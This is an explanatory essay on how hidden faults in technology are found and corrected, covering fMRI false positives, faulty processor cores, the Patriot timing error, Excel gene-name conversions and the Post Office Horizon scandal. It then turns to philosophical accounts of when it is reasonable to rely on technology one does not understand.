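Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood flow in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. A researcher who compares two groups of people in every voxel will find many differences by chance. The three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, correct for this, and neuroscientists assumed that the correction kept the probability of even one false finding anywhere in the brain at 5 percent. In one popular form of the correction, the researcher sets a threshold for each voxel, and the software reports a cluster of neighbouring voxels above that threshold only if chance would rarely produce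 a cluster that big.

Anders Eklund and his colleagues had reason to doubt the 5 percent, because they had earlier found that SPM gave false positives in up to 70 percent of analyses of single people. To find out whether group analyses had the same problem, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested all three packages on data that contained no real effect. They downloaded scans of 396 healthy people who had been given no task, divided them into groups at random, and analysed the scans as if everyone had been doing a task on a schedule. Any difference found between the groups was a false positive, so about 5 percent of the analyses should have reported one. With the looser of two common thresholds for voxels, up to 60 percent did. The stricter threshold produced far fewer false positives. They ran 1.92 million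 analyses for this version and 3 million, on 499 people, for the published one, *Cluster failure* (2016).

Neuroscientists could hardly have discovered this fault from their own results, because they run a study once, on people whose brains may really differ, and a false cluster looks the same as a true one. Eklund's group could find it because they knew the right answer in advance and repeated the analysis a thousand times for each combination of settings.

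Eklund and colleagues then looked for the cause in the theory behind the software. The theory assumes that noise in neighbouring parts of a scan is similar, and that the similarity fades with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve. In real noise, they found that the similarity faded more slowly. Signals in distant voxels tended to rise and fall together, so large clusters appeared by chance more often than the theory predicted. Noise is also smoother in some parts of the brain than in others, which the theory doesn't account for, and the false clusters were concentrated in the smoothest parts.

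While testing the packages, they also found a programming mistake in AFNI. One of its functions simulates noise to estimate how big a cluster can arise by chance, and the way it treated the edges of the simulated volume made big clusters seem less likely than they were. AFNI's developers fixed the 15-year-old mistake in May 2015. The mistake made headlines, and *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) quotes one from Wired, "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question." But the mistake was in only one of the three packages, and fixing it left the wrong assumptions about noise in place.

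The group recommended a permutation test, which needs no theory about the shape of the noise. If two groups don't differ, it shouldn't matter who is in which, so the software shuffles people between the groups thousands of times and checks how often this produces a cluster as big as the one in the real comparison. In one real study of how people process words and objects, FSL's usual method put the probability of a cluster arising by chance at about 0.02, while the permutation test put it at 0.25. A journal would normally accept only the first result as a finding.

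The group's claim about the consequences also needed correcting, because *Cluster failure* seemed to imply that the problem affected all of the roughly 40,000 published fMRI studies. A few days after publication, Nichols wrote on his blog, "There is one number I regret: 40,000." In the post, which now appears with NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he made a rough estimate from surveys of the literature. About 80 percent of the 40,000 contained original data, 59 percent of those corrected for making many comparisons, 79 percent of those used clusters, and 24 percent of those used the loose threshold or a looser one. This leaves about 3,500 papers. The journal first refused to print a correction because it concerned interpretation, not fact, but then agreed. Two years later, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the number at about 2,500 out of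 23,000.

Nichols did not say that these papers were wrong. A strong effect would survive a better test, though a result that barely reached significance might not. He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had no correction for multiple comparisons, which is arguably worse.

Other specialists tested the group's work. Some objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, so Eklund and colleagues tried more realistic ones and got essentially the same results. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the outcome also depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the original paper had not discussed. The permutation test could also produce too many false positives in studies of a single group. The 2018 paper traced this largely to signals from veins, and removing them from the scans brought the false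 positives down to the expected rate.

### Processors that go wrong silently

Nicely's Pentiums all had the same flaw because the mistake was in their design. Google engineers later found processors that made errors when others of the same design did not.

Programmers generally assume that a processor core (one of the units in a chip that carry out instructions) either works or stops in a way that somebody notices. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild, Rama Govindaraju and others at Google, calls this a fiction that careful manufacturing used to protect people from. According to a reader's summary of the paper, *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021), the problem came to light when Google's large computing clusters began to produce wrong results after a change to some code. The new code was correct, but it used certain instructions more heavily than before, and engineers traced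 the errors to a small number of machines.

Each of these machines had a defective core that had passed the manufacturer's tests. The engineers called such cores "mercurial" and found a few in every several thousand machines. A mercurial core may go wrong only in some instructions and on some inputs, and its errors are easy to mistake for software bugs. One such core made an error when it encrypted data and reversed the error when it decrypted the data, so it recovered the original, but any other core got gibberish. A user who tested that core by encrypting a file and decrypting it again would have found nothing wrong.

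Facebook's engineers described a similar search in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Files were going missing when a program decompressed them. The engineers eventually traced this to one processor core, which gave the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1 to the power 52 right. The program used this calculation to work out file sizes, and it skipped any file whose size was 0. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, gives better figures on how common such processors are. Of more than a million processors at Alibaba, about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty. At that rate, someone with one computer has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of owning a faulty processor, and has no other processor to compare it with. A company with a million processors has about 360 faulty ones, and it can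 check their results by running the same calculation on other processors.

Correcting a program cannot repair such a core. Updates to the processor's built-in instructions sometimes help, but often the operator can only identify the core and stop using it. Google's engineers couldn't say much about what was physically wrong because they had no access to the test structures that chip makers build into their processors. A forum thread about the paper, *cores that dont count*, quotes them as saying "we cannot infer much about root causes", and a commenter suggests that an open design would let outsiders investigate.

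### What it took to find them

Google's engineers traced the faults from the software to the core but could go no further because they had no access to the core's internals. Eklund's group had much better access. A data-sharing project had released the scans they needed, and they could run all three packages as often as they liked. Coe couldn't see inside the Pentium, but he had designed circuits for the same job and knew how they should behave. He could therefore learn from a list of two dozen wrong answers that meant little to most readers of the same newsgroup. Similarly, Eklund's group knew what the software assumed about noise, so they could use the false clusters in resting brains to work out where to look.

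The specialists also needed time. Nicely spent about four months ruling out explanations, including at least one real fault that was not the one he was looking for. Someone with a deadline might well have switched to another computer instead. Anyone could read AFNI's source code during the 15 years it contained the mistake, so access and knowledge were evidently not enough without a reason to test that particular function.

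These stories also cover only faults that someone found, so they give an idea of what a search requires but not of how often searches succeed.

### Would more testing by users do?

Nicely was himself a Pentium user, and users often find faults before specialists do. This suggests that more users, testing more carefully, might make much of the specialists' work unnecessary.

Users put in enough hours to meet rare faults, but they lack correct answers to compare their results with. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting the fault in the first example even once, testers would need to put in about 30 million hours, or a year's work for 15,000 people. The program's 50 million users do that much in 36 minutes. A Pentium could do about a million divisions a second, so it could get through 9 billion in a few hours. Nicely could check his results because he was computing quantities that had to agree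 with each other, and because he had kept his older computers.

Using the software more would not have helped the neuroscientists much in finding the fault, either, because each new study relied on the same assumptions. Thousands of published papers had not exposed it. Testing the software required data with a known answer, and somebody had to think of using scans of resting brains for that.

Users can test for a fault far more effectively once a specialist has told them what to try. After Coe published his two numbers, anyone with a Pentium and a spreadsheet could see the flaw in less than a minute. Ken Shoemaker, an engineer on the Pentium, thought this caused the outcry. Intel could hardly persuade customers that they would never encounter the error when they could produce it on their own computers at will.

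## How corrections reach users, and what happens when they do not

Nicely's report of the Pentium flaw would not have reached people who could explain it if somebody had not posted it online. Most corrections need a more dependable route. A user has to report the problem, somebody has to group the report with similar ones, and a specialist has to find the cause and fix it. The maker then has to distribute the fix, and users have to install it. The process can fail at any of these steps, and the user usually can't tell which one.

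### Collecting crash reports from a billion computers

Microsoft has automated much of this route with Windows Error Reporting, a service that began in 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) described the service after ten years, when about a billion computers could send it reports.

Suppose a word processor crashes. Software on the user's computer makes a short label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If the user agrees, it sends the label to Microsoft. More than 90 percent of reports stop there, because Microsoft already has enough information about that crash. Otherwise Microsoft may ask for an extract from the computer's memory, and its programmers can request more data if they still can't find the cause.

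Reports that probably have the same cause go into the same "bucket". They are first sorted by their label, and a program with about 500 rules then sorts the memory extracts more carefully. One rule skips common functions for copying memory, which often appear where a program crashed but never cause the crash. Programmers hear about a report only if it doesn't match a problem they have already solved.

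Large numbers of reports also help programmers diagnose faults. Many reports once pointed to a part of Windows that records events. The programmers found that 96 percent of the affected computers were running a particular driver (software that operates a piece of equipment) from another company, although a far smaller share of all computers had it. That company then found the fault in its own code.

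When a correction exists, the service sends the user a link to it. In 2009 it did so for 47 percent of reports about crashes in the core of Windows, often because the user was unknowingly running an old version. The link arrives just after the user has run into the fault, which is when Adams of IBM thought most corrections for rare faults were worth installing.

Even a maker who knows about a fault can learn from crash reports how common it is. In 2007 the reports showed that computers with a particular processor were crashing. The processor's maker had already found the fault and published a description of it, but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft supplied the figures. The maker quickly released a correction, and within two days the number of reports had fallen to a fifth of its peak.

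A few faults cause most of the crashes. When reports about Windows Vista were sorted into buckets by apparent fault, the 500 fullest buckets held 65 percent of them. In a trial version of Word, a quarter of the reports fell into less than 0.1 percent of the buckets, while another quarter were scattered across 92 percent. The sorting sometimes splits one fault between several buckets, and as many as 37 percent of the PowerPoint reports may have been in the wrong one, so there are probably fewer rare faults than there are buckets with few reports. A programmer who starts with the fullest bucket can still help many people quickly. One outside company dealt with its 20 most reported problems in 30 days, and its share of crashes in the core of Windows fell from 7.6 to 3.8 percent within five months.

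Glerum and colleagues also found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a fault reported by the service as one reported by a person. They explain that an automatic report records what was happening inside the program, whereas a person can describe only the symptoms. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from people reporting different kinds of faults, such as those that are harder to reproduce.

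The service depends on Windows detecting a problem, usually a crash, a freeze or a failed installation. A Pentium that gave a wrong quotient would not have produced a report, and neither would the software that found false clusters in resting brains, because both carried on working.

### A repair that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was supposed to protect the area, but it never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

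After a Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer uses its speed and the time to predict where it will appear next. The system looks only in that area, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. Since 0.1 has no finite binary form, the 24-bit result fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short, which moved the range gate by about 687 metres.

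The prediction depends on the time between two detections, so an error present equally in both times would have cancelled out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that an earlier modification had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the program but missed others, so the computer was subtracting a time with the error from a time without it.

The Army learned about the drift from Israeli users. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

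According to officials at the office, a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time and was 20 percent after eight hours, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. GAO found that the Army had not used the data to work this out. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for eight hours at a time. This would have been reasonable in Europe, where the designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, most batteries stayed in one place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

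The office nevertheless corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The new software had to travel by air and road in wartime, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February.

The crew could have avoided the fault without the new software if a message had told them to turn the system off and on again every few hours. This took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Whether it would have saved the soldiers is less certain, because people still dispute how often Patriots destroyed the Scuds they tracked.

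### Genes that turn into dates

The correction for the Patriot took days to reach its users. Geneticists have had a warning since 2004 about an error that Microsoft's spreadsheet program, Excel, can cause, but many have continued to publish work that contains it.

Excel changes entries that look like dates into dates. The gene symbol SEPT2, short for septin 2, becomes 2-Sep, and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Excel stores a date as the number of days from the start of 1900, so if someone types SEPT2 in 2016 and later changes the cell's format to text, they get 42615. The original symbol can be impossible to recover from the date alone. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such files, notes that 1-Mar may have been either MARCH1 or a different gene, MARC1.

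*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6 percent) had files with converted gene symbols. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes. Even in BMC Bioinformatics, which had published the 2004 warning, 13.8 percent of papers with such lists had the error.

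This study got a lot of attention, and Ziemann and other colleagues checked whether it had helped. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers published from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9 percent. That doesn't mean the problem had got worse since the first study, because the new study covered many more journals and also counted the five-digit numbers. Its yearly figures are more informative, with errors in 30.1 percent of papers in 2014 and 31.4 percent in 2020, and no lasting fall in between.

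Even careful scientists could miss the errors, because a list may contain tens of thousands of genes and Excel changed a few of them without notice. Users also could not permanently turn the conversion off. Following old advice could lead to errors too. In 2016 Google's spreadsheet program left gene symbols alone, while LibreOffice, a free alternative, converted them. By 2021 Google's program converted them and LibreOffice did not.

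The committee that approves human gene names eventually changed the ones that Excel was converting to dates. In 2020 MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and *The importance of being the HGNC* reports that 27 genes were renamed in total. This protects people who have never heard of the problem, provided they use the new symbols. It doesn't fix old lists, and Abeysooriya and colleagues found vulnerable names in many other species. It also doesn't prevent conversions in every language. They found the gene AGO2 converted to a date in August, probably by Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese.

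*Gene Updater* reports that 28 of 81 files with gene symbols, from papers published in June 2022, still contained date errors. This early sample is small, and many researchers were presumably still using lists they had made before the change.

Microsoft acted later still, when Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* announced a setting that lets users stop the program from turning letters and numbers into dates. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates the announcement to October 2023, 19 years after the published warning. The conversion remains on unless the user turns it off, and a geneticist who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to look for the setting. The setting also has no effect while a macro (a stored series of commands) is running.

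These errors can affect researchers who reuse a paper's gene lists, since they may be looking for a gene that has disappeared. Some scientists argue that the errors rarely affect the paper's own conclusions, which may be true because a paper seldom depends on one septin gene.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters, who run local branches of the British Post Office, spent years reporting faults in Horizon, the accounting system they had to use from 1999. The technology company Fujitsu had developed the system. If a branch had less money than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

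The High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office* describes how Horizon could show a shortfall when nobody had taken any money. In 2015 a user at Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. When the screen didn't clear, the user pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made the accounts wrong by £24,000.

A subpostmaster could see only one branch's accounts. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. Fujitsu's support staff, however, kept a log of known errors, and could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. The judgment also quotes notes of a 2010 discussion between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about a fault that had affected about 60 branches. One concern in the notes was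 that telling branches about the fault might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

Those cases continued. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, the public inquiry found that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction. Some 236 went to prison. Thousands more lost their contracts or were wrongfully suspended.

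Subpostmasters eventually compared their experiences without the Post Office's help. In 2009 a trade magazine published seven of their stories, and some subpostmasters formed a campaign group. More than 500 later sued, and the Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. In 2019 the judge found that the first version of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was not remotely robust.

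The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* quotes his finding that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." He also found that Fujitsu employees knew about the faults. The inquiry heard that 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and at least 59 others told it they had considered suicide.

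NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* notes that many witnesses had already said staff knew about the faults, but that the chairman was now saying so himself for the first time. The first volume of the inquiry's report dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and left the question of how the scandal happened for later. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) tracks the government's response to the recommendations on a public dashboard, updated in October 2026.

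Redress has also been slow. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act. The Court of Appeal had already overturned others, including 39 in one 2021 judgment. Claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute but had paid nothing.

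Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police investigation has 53 people of interest and that detectives had interviewed 13 of them under caution by May 2026. Detectives hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say they could be up to five years late without nearly twice as many investigators. There may also be more wrongful convictions to find. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

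### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement because it thought the rule was impractical and accepted the view that most computer errors are either easy to detect or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, as Horizon was arriving in branches.

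Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so a defendant who challenges this needs some evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, that evidence was in Fujitsu's error log and in the experience of other branches. A subpostmaster who had no access to either could say little more than that the figures were wrong, which a guilty person would also say. The presumption also rested on the doubtful idea that computer errors are easy to detect or due to wrong data. The Pentium gave wrong quotients that were hard to detect, even when the data was correct.

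A better rule than the old one would require whoever relies on a complex system's records to disclose the system's known errors and who could alter its data. Restoring the old rule would again oblige prosecutors to prove that ordinary devices worked when nobody seriously doubted them, and an expert who knew little about a system could still declare it sound. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, which still applied at the time.

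### What a working channel needs

The Post Office's first mistake was to treat each report of a shortfall as evidence about the person who made it. Some subpostmasters do steal, and a single shortfall doesn't show whether the cause is theft or a fault in the system. But when many people with no record of dishonesty report the same kind of problem soon after a new system arrives, there is obvious reason to suspect the system. A reporting channel works only if somebody takes such reports seriously enough to compare them, preferably somebody who doesn't lose money or a court case if the user is right.

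Specialists must also be free to say what they find. Geneticists published the Excel problem without needing anyone's permission, whereas the people who best understood Horizon worked for its supplier, whose customer was using Horizon's figures in court. Publishing the error log would have helped some guilty people invent excuses. A court could have tested such excuses by checking whether a known fault fitted the branch's records, but only if it had been told about the fault.

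Finally, users must be able to act on a correction. The crew at Dhahran could have restarted their computer if they had known when. Subpostmasters could not repair Horizon or stop using it, and they could lose their branches if they refused to accept its figures. Excel's users had a published warning and, from 2023, a setting, but many didn't know they needed either.

Many makers now avoid that last difficulty by installing corrections automatically. But a correction may contain a mistake of its own, as Adams knew. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers.

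## When it is reasonable to rely on technology one does not understand

CrowdStrike's customers had let the company change their computers without asking what each change did. Few could have judged an update even if they had read it, and refusing every update would have left them exposed to attackers. Most people are in the same position with most technology. They can't avoid relying on things they don't understand, but they can do so reasonably or unreasonably, and philosophers have given several accounts of the difference.

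These accounts are easier to compare when applied to a single device. Suppose a driver is following a satnav (a navigation device or phone app) to an address in a town she doesn't know. The satnav works out its position from the timing of signals from several satellites, matches this to a road on a map, and calculates a route. One organisation may run the satellites, another draw the map and a third write the software. The driver gets only a moving arrow and an instruction to turn left.

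### Trusting the people who made it

Modern philosophical work on trust starts from Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trust and mere reliance. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher Nguyen illustrates it with someone who walks past his office every day at five to noon. Nguyen might use this as a signal to leave for his class. If the person didn't come one day, he might be disappointed but would have no grounds for complaint. If the person had promised to knock and then forgot, Nguyen would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of real trust, and held that people can rely on objects but not trust them.

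Philosophers have since disagreed about what we expect of people we trust. Baier thought we expect goodwill, but Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Karen Jones thought that trustworthy people treat others' counting on them as a reason to act, and she described her old car as "reliable rather than trustworthy." Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone means relying on them to keep a commitment. A satnav has no goodwill, motives or commitments, so on all these accounts the driver can rely on it but can't trust it.

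The driver could still trust the people who made the satnav. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, reports the view that someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts its builders and the people responsible for maintaining it. On this view, the driver would be in the same position as Hardwig's layman, but would be trusting map makers and programmers instead of scientists.

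Nickel argues that when he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built the car, but they don't make the ignition fire when he turns the key. He argues that people can trust something to do only what they could rely on it to do, so if he trusts anything to start the car, it must be the car itself. The same applies to the satnav, since nobody at the company decided that this driver should turn left. The argument shows that trusting the maker and trusting the product are different attitudes. But they may rest on the same evidence, because what someone knows about Honda may be their best reason for expecting a Honda to start.

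In Nickel's account, people who trust a device think that it is worth relying on and also feel entitled to have it work. Someone who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry with a coin that lands on tails, but might fairly be annoyed with a coin that doesn't work in a vending machine, because coins are supposed to work there. This expectation is more than a prediction, but it needn't give anyone a claim against the mint. Nickel admits that he shows only that people have this attitude, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. He argues, however, that people may rely on technology by default when they have no particular reason to doubt it, since they could hardly live otherwise in a technological society.

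Sanford Goldberg traces such expectations to social practices. He uses the term "epistemically engineered environments" for settings in which a practice entitles people to expect an instrument to work. A motorist buying petrol, for example, can believe the figure on the pump partly because inspectors test pumps and garages expect to be caught if they cheat. In Goldberg's view, relying on an instrument differs from believing a speaker, but it too can be a form of epistemic dependence.

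This fits the satnav fairly well. Millions of people use satnavs, and companies compete to correct their maps. But a practice can be well established and still lack proper checks, as the Post Office's reliance on Horizon did. Widespread reliance on a system doesn't show that people trust it, either. Nickel discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where one researcher took the absence of recount requests and of recorded fraud as the clearest sign that voters trusted the system. Nickel replies that people who can hardly avoid a system may merely be putting up with it.

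It has also become harder to identify the people behind a technology. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes trust in engineers as "linear but indirect," because users deal with an object and presume that engineers they have never met designed it with care. When a bridge near Quebec City collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people lost confidence in its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in engineers generally. After the bridge collapse in Genoa and the Volkswagen emissions scandal, people seem to have blamed companies and government regulators as well as engineers, or instead of them. A driver who gets a bad instruction from a navigation system may not know whether the satellites, the map or the software caused it. The advice to trust the makers only if they deserve it is sound, but it does little to help her decide whether to follow an instruction.

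### Trusting the device itself

Nguyen thinks that people can also trust objects, in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Someone walking along a pavement doesn't wonder whether it will hold, while someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests every step. Both rely on the ground, but only the first trusts it. He defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect questions about that first disposition, though strong enough evidence can still raise doubts. A person who distrusts X is disposed to keep questioning it, and a person with neither disposition just responds to whatever comes up.

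Nguyen noticed the difference between relying on something and not worrying about it after another driver lost control on a country road and hit him head-on. His opinion of the average driver hadn't changed, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. Beginning climbers may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop thinking about the rope. One trainer has them jump off the wall repeatedly from a short way above their last anchor until it bores them.

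In Nguyen's view, this attitude is useful because people have limited attention and can't question everything. They treat some things as they treat their own memory, acting on the information without checking it. This also explains why some failures feel like betrayal. He would only be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but he reacts much more sharply if his steering fails or his phone starts to scroll at random, because he had made these things part of how he acts.

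He gives two reasons why trust in a technology can't simply be trust in its makers. First, some artefacts, such as machine learning algorithms and online social networks, are now beyond their makers' ability to understand or control. Second, people often have to judge an object separately from its maker. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know how people have used and abused it, not just that the manufacturer meant well.

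Trust in a device's maker is not always enough reason to rely on the device. For example, an excellent company may have made a satnav whose owner hasn't updated the map for six years. The fact that makers can't explain every output is a less decisive reason for doubt, because they may still have tested the device thoroughly, and a user could trust them to have done that.

An attitude of not questioning can't by itself make reliance reasonable, since a driver who follows a satnav into a lake has it too. Nguyen recognises this, and describes a new kind of gullibility in which people make new technology part of their lives too quickly. He and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared Google document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without asking why. This lets each of them add efficiently to what the other buys, but it would also let Google add or remove items. Software makers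 can change how their products work without users noticing, as Google could with its search engine. If a satnav's maker changed how the device chose routes, a driver's memory of good journeys would be evidence only about the old method.

Philosophers disagree about whether this attitude should be called trust. Jonathan Tallant gives his answer in the title of a paper, *You Can Trust the Ladder, But You Shouldn't*. Talk of trusting a program could do harm if it leads people to hold the program responsible for its failures and forget about the company that sold it. Reserving the word for people also causes a problem, because nobody could then be said to distrust a program. Subpostmasters had good reason to suspect Horizon but had to use it, so it would be odd to tell them that they couldn't distrust it and could only decline to rely on it.

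### What a driver can check without opening the box

The driver may still be able to find evidence about the satnav even if she can't inspect it. In 2013 Boaz Miller and Isaac Record argued that users of secret internet technologies may be unable to meet their responsibilities as believers, because they can't critically assess how, for example, a search engine arrived at its results. Dahl replied in *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* (2018) that users can acquire four kinds of reasons without looking inside. For a satnav, they might be as follows.

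| Kind of reason | Example for a satnav | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual understanding | Knowing that the route depends on a map, which can go out of date | Faults in the software |
| Expert testimony | A report by someone who tests navigation devices | Changes made since the test |
| Testing through experience | Asking for directions to a place the driver knows well | Errors on roads she doesn't know |
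| Social vetting | Other drivers' reviews and complaints | Errors that other drivers didn't notice |

None of these four is strong alone, but they miss different things, so a driver with all of them is in a much better position than one with only her own experience. Social vetting works much better for a satnav than it did for brain-imaging software, because a driver can tell when she has arrived at the wrong house.

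Nickel recommends two kinds of evidence that users can grasp without thinking about probabilities. One is that somebody will effectively punish the makers if the product fails, for example by fining them or taking business elsewhere. The other is that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the product. Both show that the makers have a strong interest in serving the user.

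Nickel argues that even when a product is reliable, it matters whether the user has good reasons for thinking so, because beliefs without good reasons are easily lost. Plato gives the same answer in the *Meno* when he considers why justification matters, given that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who can justify it. Suppose someone joins a social network because their friends have had no trouble with it, and one of those friends then exposes her own private details by mistake and blames the software. The new member may abandon a good service, but might hesitate if they knew that an independent body had checked it. Nickel adds that giving people sound reasons, instead of whatever would persuade them, treats them with respect.

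Users have to make some checks while they are using the technology. Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, describe how skilled drivers navigate with a phone, drawing on a 2012 study by Brown and Laurier of drivers' everyday troubles with GPS. Many of these troubles are mundane, such as a wrongly entered destination or a map that omits recent roadworks. At motorway speed an instruction may come too late to follow safely, or "continue" may leave it unclear whether to change lanes. Some satnavs follow traffic law so strictly that they route the driver around the block when the car park is just across a solid line.

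Skilled drivers deal with satnav problems through habits that Record and Miller call practices of trust. They look over the route before setting off, try out a new app on roads they know, compare its instructions with road signs, and ignore it when they leave the route to buy fuel. These habits require some knowledge of how satnavs go wrong, but very little of how they work.

Drivers who follow their satnavs without question sometimes appear in the news. Record and Miller mention people who drove onto railway tracks, into the sea or off a cliff. In Brazil, several drivers ended up in violent neighbourhoods, apparently after entering the wrong address, and some were injured or killed. In 2016 two Israeli soldiers following the Waze app drove into a Palestinian refugee camp, where a crowd nearly lynched them. One Palestinian died in the operation to rescue them. These cases show that a satnav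 can fail in ways that a glance through the windscreen would reveal. They don't show how often unquestioning drivers come to harm, because newspapers don't report uneventful journeys.

How much checking is enough depends on what could go wrong. Record and Miller compare a surgeon who is about to perform an operation with someone watching the same operation in a television drama. Both may believe it is safe, but the surgeon needs much better evidence. By the same reasoning, a driver going to a picnic can check the satnav's directions less carefully than one taking a patient to hospital, even though the satnav is equally accurate on both trips.

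Record and Miller mainly argue against the theory, proposed by Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, that a tool can literally become part of its user's mind. In Clark and Chalmers's example, a man with Alzheimer's disease looks up addresses in a notebook as other people look them up in memory. For the notebook to count as part of his mind, he must, among other conditions, trust it automatically. Clark later conceded that it would stop counting if the man began to double-check it, but thought this would rarely happen. Record and Miller reply that responsible drivers check their satnavs all the time. Under the theory, a satnav would then be part of a careless driver's mind but not a careful one's, which they find strange.

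This objection doesn't refute Nguyen, because he doesn't need tools to be literally part of anyone's mind. The driver can even check the satnav occasionally and still trust it in his sense, because a disposition not to question something can survive an occasional question. But if she compares every instruction with the road signs, she doesn't have the attitude he describes, and she probably drives better as a result. A defender could suggest that skilled drivers make these comparisons automatically, and so trust the satnav and the road signs together without question. Record and Miller accept that this may sometimes be right, but point out that airlines take the opposite approach to take-off and landing. One pilot goes through a checklist while the other makes each check and reports the result aloud, so that neither does it without thinking.

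### Following advice without knowing the reasons

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira asks whether people should follow advice when they have no way of knowing the reasons for it. He distinguishes knowing what an instruction requires from knowing why it was given. Someone told to close the door needs to know which door and what counts as closed, but may not know that the purpose is to stop a draught. They might then close the door and open a window to let in a breeze. Ferreira calls it *knowing conformity* when people follow an instruction and understand what justifies it, and *mere conformity* when they know only what to do.

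Ferreira's example of mere conformity is a child who stays away from a hot stove only because her parents have told her not to touch it. She avoids being burned, as does a child who knows that the stove can burn her. "My parents said so" is a poor justification in itself, but following it works because the parents are responding to the danger. Ferreira calls this the alternative method model. For any worthwhile end, there may be one method that shows why an action serves the end and another that leads to the same action without showing why. The second method is good enough if it leads to that action systematically and not by luck.

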